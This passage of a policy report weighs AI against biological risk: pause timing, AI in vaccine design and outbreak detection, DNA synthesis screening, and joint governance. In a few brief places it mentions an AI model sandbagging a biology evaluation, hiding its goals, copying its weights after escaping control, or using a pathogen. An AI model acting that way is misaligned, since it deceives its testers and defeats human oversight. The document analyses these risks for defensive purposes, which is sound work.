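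A late pause may therefore bring more safety per year but also a higher biological risk, since near-strong AI could spread the ability to make weapons. Suppose an early year of delay lowers the AI risk by 0.2 percentage points and carries a biological risk of 0.034%, while a late year lowers the AI risk by 3 points and carries a biological risk of 0.2%. The late pause is then clearly better, because the extra safety far outweighs the extra biological risk. Developers could also limit that risk by not releasing the new system during the pause, though somebody might steal it. This reasoning depends on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom predicts, and nobody can measure that progress until such a system exists.

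He prefers a flexible policy to a fixed date. In one of his models, developers test the system repeatedly, deploy it soon if it keeps passing, and wait if it keeps failing. This policy does better than choosing a delay in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

### Growth and ordinary deaths

Other models of timing include the benefits of AI as well as survival. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In this model, as Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, society chooses how long to leave AI on. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but extinction is possible every year. Growth stops when society turns AI off.

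In a simplified version, society chooses the number of years T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where δ is the annual extinction risk, g is the growth rate and u measures the value of being alive at a given level of consumption, which starts at 1. Let the risk be 1% a year and growth 10%. If u(c) = 6 + ln c, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If u(c) = 7 − 1/c, the best choice is about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Both functions give life today a value of 6, but in the second case extra consumption soon adds very little, so it isn't worth much danger.

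Bostrom, summarizing Jones, confirms that the best running time is highly sensitive to this assumption. He adds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. AI could do that by protecting against pandemics, but medicine could matter far more, because most people die of illness and old age.

Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on ordinary deaths. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching superintelligence now would increase their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

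Comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all exaggerates the case for haste, so Bostrom also allows a delay. If the AI risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the annual death rate before AI (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). When the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, immediate launch is best for any initial risk below about 19%. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

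Critics saw *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström places it among recent arguments for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration while ignoring its qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. In his preface to the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to study how to minimise existential risk, but left this out because the text was already long. Someone who gives weight to future generations could therefore accept all his calculations and still want a much longer delay.

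The paper also provides little support for hurrying AI as a defence against biological weapons. An annual death rate of 1 in 40 (2.5%) is about 74 times the annual biological risk implied by Ord's estimate. Adding that biological risk to Bostrom's model raises the highest AI risk at which immediate launch is best only slightly, from 18.6% to 18.8%.

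## How much can AI do to defend against biological threats?

AI already speeds up the design of vaccines and drugs, and researchers have used it to improve checks on synthetic DNA orders. It does much less to speed up testing, manufacturing and vaccination, which take most of the time in an emergency. Earlier detection of an outbreak could help more than faster design, but the UK government's new programme for it has yet to produce results. Work on all of these defences can go ahead without waiting for strong AI.

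### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Defenders can act before anyone falls ill. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an August 2026 overview from the vaccine alliance Gavi, identifies AI models, synthetic DNA screening and outbreak surveillance as points where people could reduce the risk.

A DNA supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and refuse a suspicious one. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reported that screening software had missed some AI-designed sequences, and that a team from several sectors then improved the software. This is a demonstrated gain for defenders, but it protects people only if suppliers install the better software and act on its warnings. A more ambitious proposal is to use AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do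 in a living thing, which biologists can't yet do reliably.

Accuracy matters because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. Staff would then have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms. AI that cut this number to 100 would let them examine each flagged order much more carefully.

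In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, the RNA biologist Jeff Coller supports a US bill that would make screening compulsory. But he warns that a single failure of the law could allow an attack, so governments also need to prepare for one that gets past the suppliers.

### Detecting an outbreak earlier

Doctors may first notice an engineered disease when patients arrive in hospital, after it has been spreading for weeks. Health agencies can look for earlier signs by sequencing genetic material from patients or sewage, and by searching health records for unusual clusters of symptoms. AI could help them search far more of this data.

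Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every D days, detecting an outbreak n days sooner reduces the number of cases at that point by a factor of

2^(n/D).

If cases double every five days, they double six times in thirty days, a 64-fold increase. Officials warned thirty days earlier might therefore have 100 cases to trace instead of 6,400. The difference would be about 1,000-fold if cases doubled every three days, and 8-fold if they doubled every ten. Officials would lose this benefit if they spent the thirty days debating whether the signal was real.

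AI also can't find a disease in samples that nobody took. If a health agency sequences samples from 1% of infected people, it has a 63% chance of sampling at least one of the first 100 cases. If it samples 0.1%, the chance is less than 10%. Sampling ten times as many people lets the agency find an outbreak at about a tenth of the size, or roughly 17 days earlier if cases double every five days. Better software helps only by recognising dangers that people might have missed in the samples they collected.

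In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will work with the country's public health, animal health and defence laboratories. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them in computing, model credits, model access and technical support. The announcement reports no results, so it is evidence of political interest but not of how early AI can detect an outbreak.

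### Designing vaccines, antibodies and drugs

AI has produced more results in vaccine design. The active ingredient of a vaccine is the antigen, which teaches the immune system what to attack. Flu and Covid-19 vaccines use antigens from strains already found in people, so protection can weaken as the viruses change. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax instead used machine learning to identify features shared by a large group of coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and Covid-19. They then designed a new antigen that combines these features.

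The University of Cambridge's *new universal vaccine technology could protect us future virus outbreaks* reports a vaccine's first human trial, in 39 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50. The vaccine was safe and triggered immune responses to the SARS and Covid-19 viruses and to related bat viruses. According to the university, this was the first human test of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations.

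The trial is good evidence that such a vaccine can be safe, but little evidence that it protects people. pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* reports that the immune responses were modest and varied between volunteers. The trial did not find broad or robust neutralising activity, the ability of antibodies to stop a virus from infecting cells. A larger trial is still needed to test whether the vaccine produces strong, broad responses. In Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026), the project's scientific leader, Jonathan Heeney, stresses that this is not a single vaccine against all infectious diseases.

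In Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, Heeney says a researcher can compare dozens or perhaps hundreds of viral sequences, while AI can search millions of possible combinations. His team might then make the best 10 to 20 antigens from that search and test each in the laboratory to choose three to six to take forward.

Other teams are at an earlier stage. The immunologist Lbachir BenMohamed, featured in CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, used AI to help create a vaccine that he believes could work against the whole coronavirus family. His team plans to test the approach in people first as a treatment for long Covid, so its value in a new pandemic is still unproven.

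AI might also make vaccine development cheaper by helping companies drop bad candidates sooner. CIDRAP gives the average cost of bringing a new vaccine to the US market as $886.8 million. Suppose testing one candidate costs $100 million and one candidate in five succeeds. A company can then expect to spend $500 million per success. If AI raised the success rate to two in five, the expected cost would fall to $250 million.

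Recent improvements in protein design also help researchers develop antibodies and other treatments. But a protein that binds to its target in a test tube can still fail as a drug. Kaelber describes a biotech company that used AI this year to improve a harmless virus that carries gene treatments, and tested it in mice after months of development. He thinks manufacturing and animal tests were probably the most expensive steps, and faster design does little to shorten either.

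### Where the time goes

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows that designing vaccines faster can save only a little time. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design two days later. US regulators authorised it for emergency use on 18 December, about eleven months later.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
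|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials, until the large trial began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until Moderna applied for authorisation | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Review by the regulator | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days, or about 0.6%. If one stage takes a share s of the total time, and AI makes that stage k times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

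1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Even instant vaccine design would speed up the overall timeline by a factor of only 1.006. Halving the 259 days of human trials would have saved about 130 days. If cases double every five days, starting vaccination two days sooner reduces the number of cases at the start by a factor of about 1.3, while starting thirty days sooner reduces it by a factor of 64.

The large trial was slow because researchers could not tell whether the vaccine worked until enough of the roughly 30,000 participants had caught Covid-19 in everyday life, and better AI would not have made them catch it sooner. The main analysis counted 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

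The US government saved time by doing several things at once. Coller recalls that Operation Warp Speed, its emergency vaccine programme, bought manufacturing capacity before anybody knew when a vaccine would be ready. Authorisation still didn't end the delay. Vaccination began in December 2020, but CIDRAP reports that January 2021 was the deadliest month of the pandemic, with an estimated 445,000 deaths worldwide.

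The Moderna example probably understates what AI could do for a less familiar disease. Moderna finished the design in two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. When nobody knows which antigen to use, design can delay everything else, as it has for HIV since the 1980s.

AI could also save time by helping researchers develop vaccines before an outbreak. Saul Faust, the Cambridge trial's chief investigator, argues that testing broad vaccines in advance could save millions of lives. If developers had already finished the early safety trials, they could skip much of that 133-day stage in an emergency. They would still need to test whether the vaccine prevented the new disease, which they can't fully do until people start catching it.

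Testing in advance also takes a long time. The Cambridge team registered its trial in November 2021, according to its entry in a public register of clinical trials, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* (2021). The results came out in June 2026, four and a half years later. Researchers would move faster in an emergency. The team had also designed its antigen by 2021, before most of today's AI existed, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the newest models can design vaccines.

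The Group of Seven has endorsed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Coller considers this too slow for an AI-designed pathogen, because the first sign of it may be patients falling ill. If an outbreak doubled every five days, it would double 20 times in 100 days, and cases would grow about a million-fold. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, cases would grow only 32-fold. Even a very fast vaccine programme therefore depends on people slowing the spread in the meantime.

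### Planning the response

Officials have to decide where to send tests, when to close schools and who gets the first doses. AI could help them compare many possible plans while the outbreak is still small. The UK lab also plans to work with the country's medicines regulator on preparing for health emergencies.

In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI can help scientists understand a new virus, develop a vaccine or treatment and mass-produce it faster. She also cites recent articles in which AI helped doctors diagnose diseases faster and more confidently. Better diagnosis would help in an outbreak, but doctors who can recognise known diseases won't necessarily recognise a new one.

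A good plan can still fail if people don't cooperate. Suppose each case would infect three other people without a vaccine, and 40% of people refuse a perfect vaccine. Each case then infects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. If only 20% refuse, each case infects 0.6 others and the outbreak shrinks. The vaccine is already perfect, so a better design could not help. The outcome depends on how many people trust it enough to take it.

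### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Coller fears that a machine will soon be able to design a pathogen faster than people can create a countermeasure. An attacker needs only one success and doesn't have to prove that anything is safe, while defenders have to keep succeeding and need trials, factories and public cooperation. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks does.

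But Coller compares designing a pathogen with producing a finished countermeasure. AI can speed up design for both sides, and both then have slow physical work to do. An attacker also has to complete every stage of an attack, whereas defenders can stop it at any stage.

Steph Guerra of RAND recommends a layered strategy in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (RAND, 2026). Suppose three independent layers of defence each stop 80% of the attacks that reach them, so 0.8% get through all three. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is then 55%, and a fourth layer of the same quality would cut it to 15%. Real layers are not fully independent, since a skilled scientist with a good AI model may be able to get past several of them.

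Defenders also have more resources. The Cambridge team could use viral sequences from surveillance programmes around the world and run its trial openly at two research hospitals. An attacker has to work in secret and usually can't test a weapon on people. The UK lab will have access to some of the leading companies' most capable models, while most attackers have to use public models with safety filters or models they can download.

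Defenders' financial advantage is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The UK lab's funding of up to £300 million is well below the average cost of bringing one new vaccine to the US market, and much of it comes as credits and services. Defenders also need to prepare for many diseases, while an attacker can concentrate on one.

People disagree about how far biology limits attackers. Jetelina notes that viruses are typically either highly lethal or highly contagious, because a virus that quickly kills its host has less chance to spread. She thinks this is very hard to get around, but not impossible. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that people can create diseases worse than natural ones, just as engineers can make materials stronger than any found in nature. His comparison is a good reason not to assume natural diseases are the worst possible, but it doesn't show how hard it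 would be to make worse ones.

Kaelber expects AI tools for biology to deliver cures before they cause harm. This is plausible because far more people work on cures than on weapons, and they can work openly. Defenders probably have the advantage before an attack, when they can refuse an order or arrest a suspect. They lose much of that advantage once a contagious disease is spreading, because the attacker has nothing left to do while the defenders have to protect millions of people.

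### Natural pandemics and other dangers

Most of these defences would also help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. A sequencing programme can detect a new virus whether it came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist. Kaelber argues that protection against AI-assisted attacks depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. Governments could therefore justify much of the spending even if they thought a deliberate attack very unlikely.

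The protection may be weaker against engineered diseases. The Cambridge researchers based their antigen on patterns in natural coronaviruses, so a vaccine that works against the next bat virus might not work against an engineered one. For weapons that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, early detection still helps doctors treat those who were exposed, but there is no exponential spread to prevent. Biological defences help against an AI system that has escaped human control only if the system uses a pathogen.

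It is also unclear how much AI already helps defenders. Moulange knows of no regular survey that measures how much it speeds up beneficial biology. Some scientists, particularly doctoral students, have told him it is transformational, but such reports may come mostly from enthusiasts. He also expects scientists to take time to adopt new tools, as they did with AlphaFold. A trial like Active Site's, but with vaccine developers instead of novices, would make it easier to compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders.

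Detection would be easier to test. Researchers could give an AI system the data from past outbreaks one day at a time, record when it first raised an alarm, and compare that date with when health officials noticed the outbreak. They would also need to run the system on data from months without an outbreak and count its false alarms, because officials will soon ignore a system that raises them often.

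## Should the two risks be addressed together?

Governments and AI companies should address the two risks together where they overlap, mainly in AI-assisted biological attacks and the oversight of powerful AI models. Elsewhere the risks need separate work, because most biological defences would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control, and research on keeping AI under control would not help with a natural pandemic.

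### What each measure protects against

| Measure | AI-assisted biological attacks | Other biological threats | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Yes, mainly by people with few resources | No | Little |
| Security of model weights | Yes | No | Partly |
| Synthesis screening | Yes | Deliberate attacks only | Only if the AI needs synthetic DNA or RNA |
| Outbreak surveillance | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI uses a pathogen |
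| Clean indoor air and protective equipment | Yes, for airborne diseases | Yes, for airborne diseases | Only if the AI uses an airborne pathogen |
| Alignment research | Indirectly | No | Yes |

Model safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. They make AI advice harder to obtain, which matters most for attackers who have no other source of expertise. They do little about loss of control, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens can still pursue a goal nobody intended. They also work only while the developer controls the model, and anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that tests of several open-weight models found them comparable in ability to the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

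A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Good security keeps thieves from taking the weights and makes it harder for an AI system that has escaped control to copy itself to outside computers. It is therefore one of the few measures that directly reduce both dangers, though it can't help once a developer has published the weights.

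Synthesis screening checks both the customer and the sequence, and it works the same way whether the customer got help from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Screening can't stop a disease that passes from animals to people, but surveillance can detect one.

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne germs before people inhale them. In a simple model of a room that an infectious person has entered, each other person's chance of infection is

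P = 1 − e^(−k/Q),

where Q is the supply of clean air and k depends mainly on how infectious the person is and how long everyone stays. If the chance is 20%, doubling the supply of clean air cuts it to about 11%, and a sixfold supply cuts it to about 4%. Nobody has to identify the pathogen first.

Protective equipment also works against many diseases, and good masks could let hospital and power-station staff keep working in a severe pandemic. Suppose each case of a disease would infect two other people, cleaner air prevents 30% of infections, and masks prevent 30% of the rest. Each case then infects 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 others, so the outbreak slowly dies out. Without these measures, about 80% of people would catch the disease. But cleaner air doesn't stop diseases that spread through water, and equipping enough buildings would be expensive.

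Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It addresses loss of control directly and might also make refusals more reliable. But a model that obeyed every user would be more dangerous in the hands of somebody planning an attack.

### How much could safeguards reduce the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey gives the clearest estimate of what safeguards could achieve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert thought that two sets of measures would cut the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, compared with a baseline of 0.3%:

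- AI companies would keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- Major economies would legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Together, the measures would remove nearly 90% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). When the experts supposed that AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus, they again expected the measures to bring the risk close to its starting level.

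These figures are expert judgements about a hypothetical situation in which leading models have private weights, but RAND found open-weight models of comparable ability. If developers keep releasing such models, governments may get only the benefit of screening. If the two sets of measures are independent and equally effective, each removes about two-thirds of the added risk. Screening alone would then reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to about 0.6%, which is still a large reduction. However, the experts may have expected one set to provide most of the reduction.

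RAND (2026) proposed a broader plan in August, with nine measures:

- **Access to information:** Three measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed-access programmes, which reserve the most sensitive tools for approved researchers.
- **Access to materials:** One measure expands the screening of products and customers for the materials an attacker would need.
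- **Detection of misuse:** Two measures cover real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- **Deterrence:** Three measures cover early warning of an outbreak, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response.

The plan is aimed at extreme cases. In an October podcast, RAND (2026) gave its threshold as an event at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. No single measure would stop every attacker capable of this. Steph Guerra, the plan's lead author, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state programme. A state might hold back if it expected to be identified as the attacker, or expected a fast response to limit the damage. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes this as treating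 public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Deterrence should work better against governments than against a cult whose members want mass death and don't fear punishment.

Companies and agencies also need to share warning signs, because one attacker may deal with several of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises this part of the plan. Activity that looks ambiguous to each AI company or supplier may form a worrying pattern when combined. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and three organisations each notice something about the same customer that is ten times as common among attackers as among other people. Each organisation's observation alone raises the probability that this customer is an attacker to only about 1 in 100,000. If the observations are independent, combining them raises it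 to about 1 in 1,000, which investigators could realistically follow up.

Even then, 999 of every 1,000 people they investigated would be innocent, so sharing customers' data would need legal limits. False alarms can also discredit a warning system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) cites BioWatch, a US programme that looks for biological agents released in cities, which lost trust because natural microbes often set off its alarms.

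Restricting data and tools could also slow medical research. Guerra told Axios that researchers should keep producing large biological datasets but reserve the most easily misused ones for legitimate scientists. Privacy rules already limit access to human genome data in a similar way because it belongs to identifiable people. However, a dataset about viruses may become sensitive only when somebody trains a better AI model on it, so regulators would have to keep reviewing which data to restrict.

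Guerra also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous biological thresholds. But some of the nine measures will take years to build, so waiting to start until AI has crossed those thresholds would leave people unprotected while the measures are built.

### Where a joint approach helps

AI-assisted attacks are the clearest case for joint planning, because progress in AI changes the value of biological defences. Righetti's GovAI model puts the annual risk of a deadly epidemic started by a very small group at 0.15% now and about 1% if AI reaches certain abilities. If screening stopped half of these epidemics, it would remove 0.075 percentage points of annual risk now and about 0.5 points if AI reaches those abilities. A health ministry that ignored AI forecasts might reject screening as too expensive shortly before it became nearly seven times as valuable. The ministry needs good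 AI forecasts to avoid this mistake, but it can get them without merging with the organisation that makes them.

The two fields can also share resources for testing. Government testers may get only a short time with a new model before its release, and they can use that time to look for both biological abilities and signs that the model would resist control. Delays in research are already a problem. At a 2025 Federation of American Scientists meeting of more than 50 experts, one participant said that the research shaping policy at the time was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

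The tests themselves have less in common, because measuring uplift requires biologists and sometimes a laboratory, while judging whether a model would deceive its developers requires people who study AI behaviour. But the two groups need each other's results. For example, a model could deliberately do badly on a biology test and appear safer than it is, so biosecurity testers need alignment researchers to help them detect this.

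A third argument for joint work is that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) might use a pathogen itself. Screening and surveillance could help to stop it, but how much would depend on the AI's other options. Suppose an AI has five independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of success, and tries them all. Blocking the biological route lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 67% to 59%. If biology were its only route, blocking it would lower the chance from 20% to zero. Biological defences are therefore much more useful against an AI of limited ability than against one far more capable than people.

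Separate agencies can also leave gaps. A health agency may think a dangerous chatbot is a matter for technology regulators, while those regulators lack the expertise to judge it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought that scattered responsibilities and a lack of advocates had held back work on AI and biology. But a merged agency would still have boundaries with other bodies, such as those responsible for cybersecurity. The Federation suggests better coordination within government and clearer expectations for companies, which would be a smaller change than a merger.

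The case for shared rules is strongest for the AI companies themselves. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring any of the following:

- security standards for model weights
- review before deployment
- outside audits
- incident reports
- a halt to a deployment

All five would help with both misuse and loss of control. A regulator with the power to halt a dangerous model could use that power whether the model might help terrorists or escape control. Separate regulators for each risk would each have to build much of the same system.

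### Where separate work is better

AI and biosecurity require different knowledge, but two experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* still wanted the fields to work together. The piece collects the views of biosecurity experts from interviews that appear to date from about 2023. One expert thought it unrealistic to expect AI developers to become specialists in biosecurity, and wanted to give them tools that would make their work safer. Another complained that people from the technology field have often made biology sound easier to misuse than it is, and wanted specialists in AI, biosecurity and security to discuss the risks.

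The two risks also call for different levels of secrecy. Alignment researchers can often help one another by publishing a model's failures, whereas a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. A joint institution that kept everything secret would slow alignment research, and one that published everything could spread dangerous information. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting proposed publishing the main findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Institutions can therefore handle sensitive information separately and still do some of the work on both risks together.

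Many biological defences don't depend on AI. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought controlling access to materials might work better than regulating AI. Governments can improve ventilation, stockpile masks and require screening without agreeing on when strong AI will arrive.

Even so, some of these defences will have to change as AI improves. Another of the experts thought that only governments could afford to develop screening software that keeps up with AI design tools. Air cleaning is much less affected by AI, because a filter doesn't need an update when somebody designs a new virus.

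A narrow focus on AI-assisted attacks could also draw money away from preparing for natural pandemics. RAND's podcast gives estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 million to 100 million people and that smallpox killed 300 million to 500 million during the twentieth century. Since 1918, influenza and Covid-19 have caused at least five pandemics that each killed more than 100,000 people, which implies a chance of roughly 4.6% a year. Natural pandemics would therefore remain more frequent even if the risk of a human-caused epidemic of that size rose to the survey's 1.25% a year, although an engineered disease might kill far more people.

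Adding AI to biodefence doesn't have to displace this work. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, added AI to its existing technology programme as the sixteenth priority. The Commission wants money for surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Keeping skilled people in the field may be harder. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours knew several people who had left biosecurity for AI within a year, and feared that the shift would be a mistake if it lasted.

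Alignment researchers have reason to worry that addressing the two risks together could draw attention away from loss of control. Politicians may find it easier to imagine a terrorist using a chatbot than an AI system that hides its goals. If they came to think of AI safety mainly as preventing chatbots from discussing pathogens, they could achieve that and do almost nothing about loss of control. Governments and funders could reduce this danger by giving alignment research its own budget, which they could not spend on filters or screening.

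### Could half of AI risk be biological?

The case for joint work would be much stronger if AI-assisted biology accounted for half of the catastrophic risk from AI. One online discussion of this idea began with Metaculus forecasts of what might cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The probabilities for the causes added up to 132%. The original poster assumed that the extra 32 points represented catastrophes with more than one cause, and guessed that about 15 of them involved both AI and biology. That would make almost half of the AI risk biological, which the poster found suspiciously high.

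The calculation is too weak to support the claim. Different people answered each question, so the probabilities could add up to more than 100% without any overlap. If forecasters had overestimated every cause by the same proportion, dividing each figure by 1.32 would bring the total to 100%. The figure for biology would fall from 27% to about 20%, and there would be no excess left to explain.

One participant argued that the true share was far below half, because few attackers are sophisticated enough to make a biological weapon with near-human AI, AI also speeds up defence, and a disease ten times worse than natural ones seemed very unlikely. The participant also thought that if AI became far more capable than people, humanity would be vulnerable in so many ways that blocking one would hardly matter. Someone replied by asking which other attack could work better than a pathogen.

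Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, divided as follows:

| Kind of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| A person uses AI to make a pathogen | 3% |
| An AI that has escaped control uses a pathogen | 2% |
| An AI that has escaped control uses other means | 2% |
| Other misuse or accidents involving AI | 3% |

In this example, the biological share is 30% if only deliberate misuse counts, and 50% if every AI catastrophe involving a pathogen counts. Someone could therefore defend "half" or "much less than half" with the same beliefs. Biological defences could address five percentage points of the risk and alignment research could address four, including two points that either could address.

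### Should AI funders look beyond loss of control?

A May 2023 proposal urged Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on both AI and biological risks, to pay more attention to AI dangers other than loss of control. It estimated a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe if strong AI arrives by 2070. It divided such catastrophes into scenarios based on how intensely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one AI system or several become dominant, and whether the systems are aligned.

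The proposers estimated how often each scenario would involve loss of control, and how often humanity would be unable to recover. Overall, loss of control accounted for 35% of the catastrophes, and about 63% of those were unrecoverable. The other 65% of catastrophes were less likely to be permanent, with about 35% unrecoverable. The chance of an existential catastrophe was therefore

0.26 × 0.35 × 0.63 ≈ 5.7%

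from loss of control, and about 6% from everything else.

This near-equality depends heavily on the proposers' guesses. If loss of control accounted for half of the catastrophes and the chances of recovery stayed the same, the existential risk from it would rise to about 8%, and the risk from the other catastrophes would fall below 5%. The 6% includes other dangers, such as AI-assisted nuclear war, so it isn't an estimate of biological risk alone.

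Their recommendation is more convincing than their numbers. They wanted Open Philanthropy to consider safeguards against AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war because it already worked on both AI and biological risks. Such safeguards could be worthwhile even if the true risk were half their estimate, provided few other funders were supporting them. But equal risks don't justify equal spending. If another $10 million could reduce either the risk from loss of control by 0.1 percentage points or the risk from AI-assisted pandemics by 0.02 points, the money should go to alignment research even if pandemics were the larger risk.

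### What companies and governments do now

AI companies already address the two risks together to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework with thresholds for both biological misuse and AI that could speed up its own development. The Belfer Center considers such frameworks useful, but notes that they aren't standardised and that competition can weaken them. The frameworks also depend heavily on each company's own choices, as when Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons.

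Governments have set up institutes that test AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST has built up its ability to check models for threats to national security. These institutes would be a good place for biological and loss-of-control testers to share access to models. But even reliable test results are of limited use unless somebody has the power to act on them.

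The Biological Weapons Convention, the international ban from the 1970s, is also poorly suited to the challenges AI creates, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. The report summarises a 2025 workshop in Paris with about 25 experts.

In June 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies jointly asked US legislators to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and on sales of the machines that make them. Their open letter, included in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also asked that suppliers keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that had passed the first check. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, as well as biologists, former security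 officials and executives of DNA suppliers.

The letter's signatories called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", though they saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barrier. Press coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it was. In the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the executives warn that AI makes it "too easy" to create biological weapons. The signatories also wrote that support for screening doesn't depend on any one view of AI, which helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside people who expect strong AI soon.

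The letter shows that people who disagree about AI can agree on a biological defence. It is weaker evidence that AI companies would accept comparable rules for themselves, because most of the duties it proposes would fall on DNA suppliers. Several suppliers also signed, but they had a commercial reason, since companies that already pay for screening would benefit from a law that made their competitors pay for it too.

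### The law on synthesis screening

Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop shared safeguards, and many of the largest still screen without being legally required to. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that two decades of encouraging voluntary measures have not produced adequate coverage. If suppliers with 90% of the market screened their orders, they would probably stop fewer than 90% of attackers, because a determined attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

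The United States has promoted nucleic acid synthesis screening mainly through conditions on research funding. The White House issued a screening framework in April 2024, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced matching requirements that October. US policy already treats screening partly as an AI safeguard. According to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the framework describes screening as a way to reduce the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology.

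The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as workable for federally funded science. But the policy doesn't cover people who buy DNA with private money, and only Congress can close this gap nationally. A bill in Congress would direct federal agencies to create a national screening framework, and California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in the state.

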